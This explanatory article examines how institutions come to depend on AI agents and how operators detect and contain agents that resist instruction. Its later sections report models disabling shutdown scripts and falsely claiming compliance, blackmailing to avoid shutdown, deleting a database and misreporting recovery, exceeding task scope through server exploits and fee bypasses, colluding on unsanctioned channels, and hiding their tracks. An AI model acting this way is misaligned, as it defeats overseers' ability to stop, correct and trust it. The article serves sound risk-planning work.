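# Institutional dependence on AI systems that become unpredictable or resist instruction

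## What it means to depend on an AI system that may not obey

Governments, firms and utilities increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to plan work, run vehicles, manage networks and operate equipment. Institutional dependence means that an organisation cannot perform one of these functions acceptably without a particular AI system. This becomes a practical problem when the system stops, gives wrong results, behaves in ways its operators cannot predict, or keeps running after someone with the authority to halt it has told it to stop.

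*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case that illustrates most of the difficulty. A military logistics office uses an AI system to redirect shipments. An operator discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to make changes, and the main screen acknowledges the order. But a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps changing shipments through a separate service, past the point when anyone could safely cancel them. Because the operator has seen a confirmation, they have no immediate reason to look further.

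The AI system in this invented case need not be clever or hostile, since the suspension may never have reached the separate service. Most failures that institutions have actually faced were ordinary outages or suppliers withdrawing products. AI systems did exceed their instructions during 2026, but the incidents that the article cites were contained and caused little harm outside the tests.

### Agents, providers and dependence

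The software in the example is an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into two parts. The model is the trained program that works out what to do next. The harness is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools, which determines what the agent can do. The confirmation on the logistics screen could be accurate and still useless because an instruction that reaches only the model, or only one of several harnesses, leaves every other account and permission active.

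Most offices rent their AI system from a provider, the company that develops or hosts it, and the provider may update the system, restrict it or end the contract. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, another opinion piece, argues that for mission-critical AI the US government must keep the power to stop the system, freeze an approved version, return to a previous one, and continue essential work if the relationship with the vendor fails. An office can have some of these powers without the others, and it will hesitate to stop a system if it has no way to carry on afterwards.

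The logistics office depends on its agent if its staff cannot route enough shipments in time when the agent is off. An office that owns its lorries and employs experienced people may still depend on the agent if nobody there has planned a convoy by hand for three years. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations ask whether they could restore human decision-making. To do so, they must have kept the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and working arrangements for deliberation. The fallback is whatever takes over the function, whether people, procedures or another system.

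A fallback is no help if the same cause disables it too. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many units, or a system and its backup, at the same time. Suppose the office keeps a reserve agent from a different vendor, but both vendors rent the same underlying model. A bad update to that model would reach both agents at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents which share a base model or tools may show correlated failures, but that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. The reasoning is not specific to AI, though, since the failure of a shared cloud host or login service would also disable both agents.

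### Four conditions of a system

A system is unavailable when it has stopped or its provider has withdrawn it. In the logistics office, the screen shows an error and shipments keep to their last routes. The operator knows almost at once, and the system itself does nothing to make matters worse. The operator then has to start the fallback and find out how long it must last, because an hour-long outage and a permanent withdrawal can look identical at first.

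A faulty system runs but gives wrong outputs, and staff can find and repair the cause. For example, the agent might send lorries to a depot that closed last month because its table of depots is out of date. It would do so every time until staff corrected the table. The danger is that staff may be slow to notice, because the screen looks normal and a wrong order looks like any other. Staff should stop using the affected outputs, trace the cause, and then review everything the agent issued before they noticed.

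Operators of an unpredictable system can no longer forecast its behaviour well enough to rely on it. Suppose the depot table is correct, but the agent routes a shipment sensibly on Monday and sends a near-identical one four hundred kilometres out of its way on Tuesday, and the office cannot find the reason in the logs. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often cannot explain a general-purpose model's behaviour, anticipate specific failures or show that they will not occur. A repair may therefore never come, and the office would do better to reduce what the agent may do without a person's approval, or to stop using it. An unpredictable agent may still halt promptly whenever someone tells it to.

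An AI system resists instruction when it carries on despite an authorised person's order, evades the order or undoes it, whatever the cause inside the system. The logistics agent did this after the suspension. At first the operator sees only the confirmation, and the first sign of trouble may be a telephone call from a depot with the wrong cargo. Repeating the order achieves little. Staff have to go past the agent to the accounts and services through which it acts, withdraw its access there, cancel the jobs still in the queue, and check the result against records that the agent cannot alter. This is containment, which means stopping a system from acting further before anyone removes its faults or restores the service. If the system had only gone down, planners could have started routing by hand straight away. Here they have to wait for containment, because while the agent still issues changes,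 the same lorries would receive two conflicting sets of orders.

Containment also has a deadline. The Eurasia Review article includes the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the intervention and confirm that it worked. A kill switch, which is any technical means of shutting off an AI system or access to it on command, works only after a person has completed the first two steps. A circuit breaker removes that wait because it is set up in advance to halt or disconnect a process automatically when a measurement passes a fixed limit. In the logistics office, it might freeze all changes once the agent had redirected more than fifty shipments in an hour.

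The definition of "resisting" counts only what happened after an authorised order, so the word need not imply a will. A badly wired suspension button counts as much as a deceptive model. *The 'War Games' Problem*, a law scholar's article in Homeland Security News Wire, makes a related complaint about headlines in which agents "go rogue". It argues that they suggest the companies could have done little, when software without specified limits will predictably try every route to its objective. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it doesn't apply to this definition.

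The right repair depends on the cause of the failure. According to a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, developers can often reduce errors that come from ignorance or chance by improving the system's competence or correcting a specific fault. But when a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning ability can strengthen the unwanted behaviour. An operator cannot tell in the first hour which of these has happened and has to close the accounts either way, but whoever later decides whether to switch the agent back on needs to know.

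### Three definitions of loss of control

Officials and researchers use a broader term for such cases, loss of control, but disagree about what it covers. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The wording in the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was "no clear path to regaining control", which remains in the new edition's glossary. The revised definition makes clear that a scenario counts even if people know how to regain control, as long as doing so would be extremely costly.

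Bengio and colleagues exclude ordinary misbehaviour from this definition and treat it as a reliability problem. They also exclude "passive" loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance, and they discuss similar scenarios only in part, under human autonomy. This second exclusion is awkward for anyone concerned with dependence, because passive loss of control is dependence across a whole society.

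*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) was written for RAND, a US research organisation that advises governments. It defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Control need not be hard to recover, so an agent that staff stopped within the hour could qualify if the consequences might have been catastrophic. Whether an incident qualifies depends largely on the words "adequately" and "potentially", and the definition gives no measure for either. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

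A graded account comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception and related risks. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic impact of 12. They then placed those 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The result is a scale with three degrees:

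- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction. The other four fall here.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion upwards, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Deviation is on the scale but does not count as loss of control proper. The table applies the three definitions to particular events. Some entries, especially in the RAND column, are a matter of interpretation.

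| Event | Bengio and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's outage stops the logistics system for a week | No | No | No |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions | No | Only if the consequences could be catastrophic | Deviation |
| The logistics agent changes shipments after its suspension | Only if regaining control is extremely costly | Only if the consequences could be catastrophic | Deviation, unless losses approach $1.4 billion |
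| An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems; hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow | Yes | Yes | Bounded |
| A society can no longer manage without AI and cannot agree to switch it off | Passive form, outside the main definition | Unclear | Outside the study's scope |

The dollar boundary has a weakness that matters for the logistics case. Stix and colleagues used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot represent an event that does little economic damage but is very hard to stop, such as an agent that nobody can remove from a minor supply system. They do acknowledge that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. Their evidence that the term excludes small events is also weak, because it rests on 12 scenarios from literature written mostly to describe disasters.

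Wider definitions of loss of control have appeared in 2026. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), applies the term whenever people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it when a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. The logistics case fits both definitions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that control may be lost to a system with no goals of its own, so unpredictability alone can be enough, though it leaves such cases out of its review of the evidence.

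The choice of definition affects planning because emergency plans often use a definition as their trigger. If the logistics office adopted Bengio and colleagues' wording, its agent could misdirect several hundred shipments without triggering the emergency plan. Under the UN panel's wording, any failed suspension might count as an emergency. Stix and colleagues warn against both "crying wolf" over small events and missing early signs of large ones.

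The strict definition is more useful for deciding where money should go. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts it and treats its two cases separately. Where regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a response plan. Where it would be impossible, a response plan is worthless, and the money has to be spent earlier, on making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over. Gruetzemacher also lists long overdependence on AI among the accidental routes to loss of control, which is close to the passive form that Bengio and colleagues set aside. Evidently, people who quote the same definition can still plan for different events. An institution does best to keep "loss of control" for the strict sense and to plan separately for the logistics case, as resistance to instruction, with a much lower threshold for acting.

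### Four functions

Institutions already use AI in the four functions where dependence would matter most. In planning, The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes tools that help defence analysts triage alerts and draft courses of action. In transport, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities. In communications, mobile operators use machine learning to forecast traffic and adjust their radio equipment. In infrastructure, Bengio and colleagues list energy management among the safety-critical settings for AI agents.

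These uses differ in how much the system does before a person reviews its work. A bad draft plan does harm only if someone accepts it, and a tool that only drafts has little opportunity to resist instructions. When a driverless car or a network controller makes an error, it affects traffic or the network before anyone has reviewed it.

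## How institutions become dependent

A tool that only drafts can turn into one that acts, without anybody deciding that the office should depend on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this might begin with AI systems that write emails and handle administration. People then entrust them with more critical decisions, because a firm that kept its human managers would be at an immediate economic disadvantage. The logistics office from the previous section would become dependent through several steps, not necessarily in a fixed order, each of which makes something harder to reverse.

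### From assistance to reliance

At first the agent proposes routes, and a planner accepts or changes each one. The planners accept nearly all of them, so the manager lets the agent send its routes unless someone objects within ten minutes. The manager could change this setting back in a moment, but the planners no longer draw up their own routes, which were the office's only independent standard for judging the agent's. Without them, nobody can tell after a year how often a person would have chosen differently.

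The office then rebuilds its procedures and software around the agent. Depots can now order an hour before dispatch instead of a day, and the stock database supplies data only in the agent's format. To return to manual planning, the office would have to change its software, its contracts and every depot's timetable. The office also loses bargaining power. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) makes this argument about public services in *Managing the AI Future*, using the example of a possible purchase of AI for the Kurdistan Region of Iraq's digital payroll, which serves more than 800,000 people. Before signing, officials can require a procedure that names who may pause the system or reverse its decisions. Afterwards, they would be making demands of a supplier they cannot easily leave. The argument is strongest for the institutions she has in mind, which have few lawyers or engineers and face repeated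 shocks. A large ministry may get another chance to negotiate when its contract comes up for renewal.

Staff are the hardest thing to replace. Social Europe's *AI’s Real Danger Is What It Does Well* cites a UK government trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. Managers who see savings like these are tempted to produce the same output with fewer people. They cut junior posts first, where people learn to exercise judgement, and see nothing wrong because output holds up. An office can buy software in months, but it needs years to train an experienced planner, and the people who could do the training may have left. The trial is evidence of the time saved, but it did not show that the civil servants lost any skill.

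Meanwhile the manager cancels the licence for the old routing program and lets the contract with a backup haulage broker lapse. Each saving is sensible, since paying for unused capacity looks like waste. If the office later wants either one back, it has to buy it again, and the old supplier may have closed or rebuilt its product on the same model that the agent uses.

Finally, other organisations come to rely on the agent's output. Depots keep less reserve stock because deliveries arrive on time, and hauliers plan their drivers' shifts from its forecasts. The office can no longer return to manual planning on its own, because the slower plans would leave the depots short. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry with this problem. After its logistics system has rerouted supplies for six months, officials find the system's outputs difficult to override without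 disrupting operations. The system also gives its overseers justifications that obscure how much it decides alone. But officials would have much the same difficulty overriding a system that hid nothing, because the supply chain would still have adjusted to it.

### Bainbridge's argument and the evidence on lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can leave people less able to take over when a machine fails. Designers automate the tasks they can, leaving operators to monitor the machine and do the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest. When the machine fails, operators have to take over in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than routine operation. But their skills fade without use, and the machine now does the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems,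 which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

If she is right, people who have worked with automation for a while should do worse without it. Researchers have tested this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

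Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known result in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software entered routine use and in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

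The study was observational, however, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season or some other trend may have lowered the rate. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have begun to pay less attention, in which case they might recover quickly.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as a proxy for the adenoma detection rate. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For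 the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, the inexperienced group's gain while using the software was significant, but neither group's performance afterwards differed significantly from its starting point, so the software seems to have caused no lasting gain or loss of skill.

The trial does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect. The two studies also measured slightly different situations. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the software at all, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it during a period when their centres routinely used it. Doctors who expect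 to have the software again soon may look less carefully when working without it.

Some evidence even points in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with computer-aided detection did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study was retrospective and included six endoscopists.

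The evidence on deskilling is mixed, and it comes from doctors who kept performing colonoscopies throughout. The planners in the logistics office stop planning, perhaps for years, which is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind and probably worse. An office can also lose skill even when each person in it keeps theirs. Social Europe argues that much of an institution's judgement is unwritten knowledge held by a community, such as which line in a budget hides a real problem. If half the community leaves and no juniors replace them, the knowledge is lost, and a trial that follows the same 13 doctors cannot detect that loss.

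### Many institutions, few providers

Dependence becomes more dangerous when many institutions depend on the same few companies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections by which a company's software sends requests to a model. Menlo Ventures, which published the survey, has invested in Anthropic, so the figure calls for some caution. The figure also measures usage rather than dependence, so it doesn't distinguish a firm that could change provider in an afternoon from one that would need two years.

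In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, named reliance on outside suppliers and supplier concentration among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in finance. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), at the London School of Economics, advises financial supervisors to monitor vendor concentration and to favour domestic or collaborative AI engines in their own work. A domestic engine would protect a supervisor from decisions made abroad, but it would not reduce concentration if every other authority and bank in the country also adopted it.

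When many firms in an industry rely on the same AI system, a single fault can make them all fail at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that systems built on humans are inherently less likely to suffer correlated failures, since two hundred planners, for example, make different mistakes on different days.

Institutions that share a cloud host can also lose service at the same time. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and Aqrawi-Whitcomb reports that Amazon advised customers to move their workloads out of its Middle East region. A government can also cut off many institutions at once by law. Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* cites a US order restricting some of Anthropic's models, which showed European users that they could lose access overnight.

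### Gradual disempowerment and slow capture

Some researchers think that the same process could run through a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only step by step and no system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has roughly six premises:

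1. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI systems will become more competitive than people in almost all of these roles.
3. Institutions will adopt them, because those that refuse will lose to those that don't.
4. Once institutions need people less, people lose the leverage that came from being needed, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken as well.
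5. Losses in one area add to losses in the others. A firm with few human workers can still lobby for laws, for example, and AI-made culture can persuade people to hand over more.
6. Past some point people can no longer reverse the process.

The argument does not require any AI system to resist instruction, since each may do exactly what its institution asks. Premise 3 describes ordinary economic competition, as the logistics office illustrates. Premise 2 is a forecast about future systems. Most of the disagreement is about whether people would give up their leverage (premise 4) and whether they could get it back (premise 6).

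Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people who stand to lose would organise and that the conflict would change the technology's direction. This is a good objection to any claim that the outcome is likely by default, but it offers less reassurance. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so opposition would have to come before premise 4 became true, and Jedlička does not claim that it would come in time or succeed.

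*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a direct response to the argument, says that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably acts on the intentions and interests it is supposed to serve, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. It also says that people might deal with the problems as they emerge. The essay guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but this number should carry little weight. The point about dealing with problems as they emerge is more important, but it assumes that somebody notices them. In the logistics office, the manager watched output, which stayed high at every step.

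*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three stages: the transfer of authority to AI, the loss of meaningful human agency, and the loss of any realistic way to restore that agency. It calls for separate evidence of each. Delegation alone is little evidence of the later stages if people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By this standard, there is good evidence that institutions delegate, some evidence that delegation can weaken human judgement, and hardly any yet that the loss of agency would be permanent.

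A related idea, slow capture, occurs when one system or provider becomes impossible to dislodge because its position keeps strengthening itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version called "substrate capture", where the substrate is the shared environment in which AI agents operate, such as a marketplace. An agent with a good reputation attracts more business, which strengthens its reputation, so it can stay ahead even if a rival's work is better. Successful agents could also strengthen their position by using their earnings to buy more computing power. An experiment found that more capable agents get better terms when they negotiate with other agents, which supports the start of this second loop, but the rest is extrapolation. Slow capture could also happen while people as a group kept plenty of power, since the owners of the entrenched system might hold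 it.

These slow processes are a problem for Gruetzemacher's recommendation to use circuit breakers against accidental loss of control, including overdependence. Gruetzemacher argues that the dynamics stop once something breaks the link between the systems involved. A circuit breaker works for two trading agents driving up each other's bids, but not for an office whose planners have forgotten how to plan. There, tripping it stops the agent, and therefore the shipments, without restoring the planners' skills.

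### Whether formal authority can outlast practical control

Much of this literature claims that people may keep the right to make decisions after they have lost the ability to make them. The sociologist Max Weber drew the underlying distinction between the formal right to issue a command and the probability that anyone will obey it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that overseers may keep their formal authority but lose practical control if an AI system changes faster than they can understand and challenge it.

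*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how a government office could become dependent on an AI system. A minister still signs every decision, but the system filters the records and drafts the options beforehand, so it has settled most of what would have informed the choice before the minister sees it. The paper draws on a long line of research showing that human subordinates gain latitude by controlling procedures and information when their superiors cannot keep up with complex work. The claim is therefore well supported for human officials, but it extends to AI systems only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because the minister lacks time and independent information in both cases.

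Three tests could help show whether this had happened in the logistics office. The first is whether the commanding officer rejects a plan containing a deliberate error. An officer who doesn't lacks information or attention. The second is whether staff can produce a different plan in the time available. If they can't, the officer has no alternative to choose. The third is whether the agent's accounts carry out the change. If they don't, the order isn't reaching the system. These tests would be more informative than the officer's approval rate, since an officer who approves 99% of the agent's plans may have stopped deciding or may be receiving good plans. Each test detects a different loss of control, which needs its own remedy.

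A lack of public failures would not settle the question. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that smoothly running AI workflows can absorb errors into internal processes, so that the public sees fewer failures. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens. It also makes the theory difficult to refute, since its supporters could count both scandals and the absence of scandals as evidence. That is a reason to run the tests above rather than wait for a failure.

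*The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that when the commanding officer loses control of an agent, control moves to whoever sets the agent's objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. In the logistics office, this could be a contractor whom no senior officer has met. The paper's argument depends on the premise that an agent has no ambitions of its own and simply carries out its configuration. That premise fits ordinary software better than it fits the agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026. Where it does hold, the institution can use the fairly conventional remedy of identifying the people who configure the agent and holding them accountable.

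### The case that dependence is manageable

Dependence on a technology is normal and usually worth it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming separate species with their own aims. Hospitals depend on electricity, for example, and keep generators in case it fails. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue more narrowly that even artificial general intelligence offers no prospect of a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, government offices will still need people, and premise 2 of the disempowerment argument fails for government.

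*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same comparison with electricity as a warning, since societies cannot shut off their power grids without immense cost. Both uses are fair. People have managed their dependence on electricity mainly by making supply reliable and keeping backups for essential uses, and they have largely given up the option of doing without it. That is acceptable because nobody expects to have to switch off the grid because of decisions it makes. An institution may have to switch off an AI system for that reason, and it would then need a backup that can replace the system's judgement as well as a backup supply of power.

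AI can also add redundancy. A ministry with four planners for work that needs ten is already fragile, and an agent that covers for absent staff makes it less so. Aqrawi-Whitcomb notes that overstretched public institutions stand to gain the most from AI for this reason. An agent and a human planner can also check each other's routes, and each can take over if the other fails. This protection lasts only as long as the ministry keeps both. If it cuts the planners because the agent works well, it will again have a single point of failure, and its output figures will not show the change. Social Europe proposes a dependency index to measure this, which would record what an institution's people can still do without the system.

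## How systems depart from instructions and how an institution would notice

An AI agent can depart from its instructions in several ways, and an operator may be unable to tell them apart. The instructions may be ambiguous, or the agent may pursue its goal beyond what anyone authorised. Its inputs or underlying model may change, or other agents may influence it. It may also work against an instruction that it interpreted correctly.

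### Five routes to departure

In July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model, Claude Haiku 4.5 from the AI company Anthropic, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic provisionally believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Instructions are often ambiguous in this way, and people usually fill the gaps with common sense.

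An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing a clear goal. Another Claude model ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands and finish the calculations it had been assigned. Its task did not include running commands on someone else's server. In the logistics office, an agent might split one large fuel order into six small ones to stay below the limit that requires a signature. Training can encourage this kind of behavior. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools.

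An AI system can behave differently under the same instructions when its environment or the model version changes. One unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) tested its models on a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models behaved better in this test, but an institution could see harmful actions increase under the same instructions if its provider released a worse version.

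Agents can also influence one another. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used those accounts. A later agent's instructions alone would not have explained its behaviour.

A system deliberately resists an order when it identifies the order as an obstacle and chooses actions because they defeat it. This is narrower than resisting instruction, which needs no intent. The best way to distinguish deliberate resistance from the other ways systems depart from instructions is to re-run the agent in an isolated copy of the situation and change one thing at a time.

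| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous order | State the missing limit | The agent complies |
| Goal pursued past its scope | Keep the limit clear and add a permitted way to finish | The agent takes the permitted way, but breaks the limit again when that way is blocked |
| Changed input or model | Restore the earlier data or version | The behaviour disappears |
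| Influence of other agents | Run the agent alone, without their messages | The behaviour disappears |
| Deliberate resistance | Keep the order clear, leave no task to finish, and vary the signs of observation | The agent still evades the order, especially when it appears unobserved |

A departure from instructions can have several causes at once. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that some prompts were misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. But the faulty prompts explain only part of what happened, because agents also exceeded the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

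### Experiments in which models resisted shutdown

In the best-known experiments on resistance, described by the Institute for Security and Technology, Palisade Research gave models a task in a sealed environment and tested whether they would let the environment shut down before they had finished. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working, sometimes even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did this in 79 of 100 initial trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made the behaviour less common, but some models still did it. Palisade also recorded models that claimed to have complied while describing steps they had taken to prevent the shutdown.

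The Institute for Security and Technology classes this behaviour as self-preservation, but that reading is disputed. A more modest interpretation is that the models had two conflicting orders, to finish the task and to permit the shutdown, and that their training had mostly rewarded finishing. The drop in this behaviour after clearer instructions supports this interpretation for some cases. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the remaining cases, but the models could still have been pursuing the task beyond its intended scope, since they went on to do it. A model that disabled the script when it had nothing left to finish would be much better evidence of self-preservation.

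*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental scenarios from the previous year in which models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since attributed this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic also says it has fully removed the behaviour from newer models.

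It would be unwise to rely too heavily on that assurance. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the results of the alignment assessment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in service, or it may behave worse because it is playing along with an obviously staged scenario. The experiments show that current techniques can produce models that disable an off switch, but a logistics office cannot infer from them how often its own agent would do so.

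### Agents that exceeded their authority

Evidence from outside the laboratory was sparse before 2026. In one 2025 case, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told staff that they could not restore the data. This meets the definition of resisting instruction. The Institute for Security and Technology also says that the agent concealed its error to prevent people from intervening. The actions alone don't establish that motive, because an agent trying to make the software's checks pass again might have produced much the same records.

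The largest incident of 2026 began in a cyber test at OpenAI. According to Paubox (2026), a company blog, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents pursued a goal beyond its scope, and communication among them probably made the incident much worse.

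AISI's incident was smaller, but AISI has described it in more detail. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the volunteer refused the code.

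The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in one of its 35 runs, while Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The Mythos 5 rate is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the agents reused one another's accounts, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also never told the agents to avoid contacting outsiders, and it says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

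Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in hacking exercises built by the same partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, which suggests that it is risky to deploy an agent without a way to stop and ask for help.

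On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* added a group of less serious cases, including the police tip and the university server. Some involved US government websites. Several occurred in ordinary internal use, which makes them more relevant to employers than the hacking tests. In one, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 when the model bypassed the fee for querying a state agency's public data.

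| Incident | Setting | When it happened | When people discovered it | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI cyber test | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Break-in at a real company |
| AISI's tests | Cyber test with deliberate internet access | 25–28 July | 28 July | None in the real world |
| Three Claude intrusions | Cyber tests connected by mistake | From April | Review began on 23 July | Package ran on 15 systems and exposed credentials; a company lost records |
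| Early Opus 4.6 | Cyber test connected by mistake | January | August | Break-in at outside systems |
| False police tip | Automated web test | 18 July | 28 September | Police spam filter caught it |

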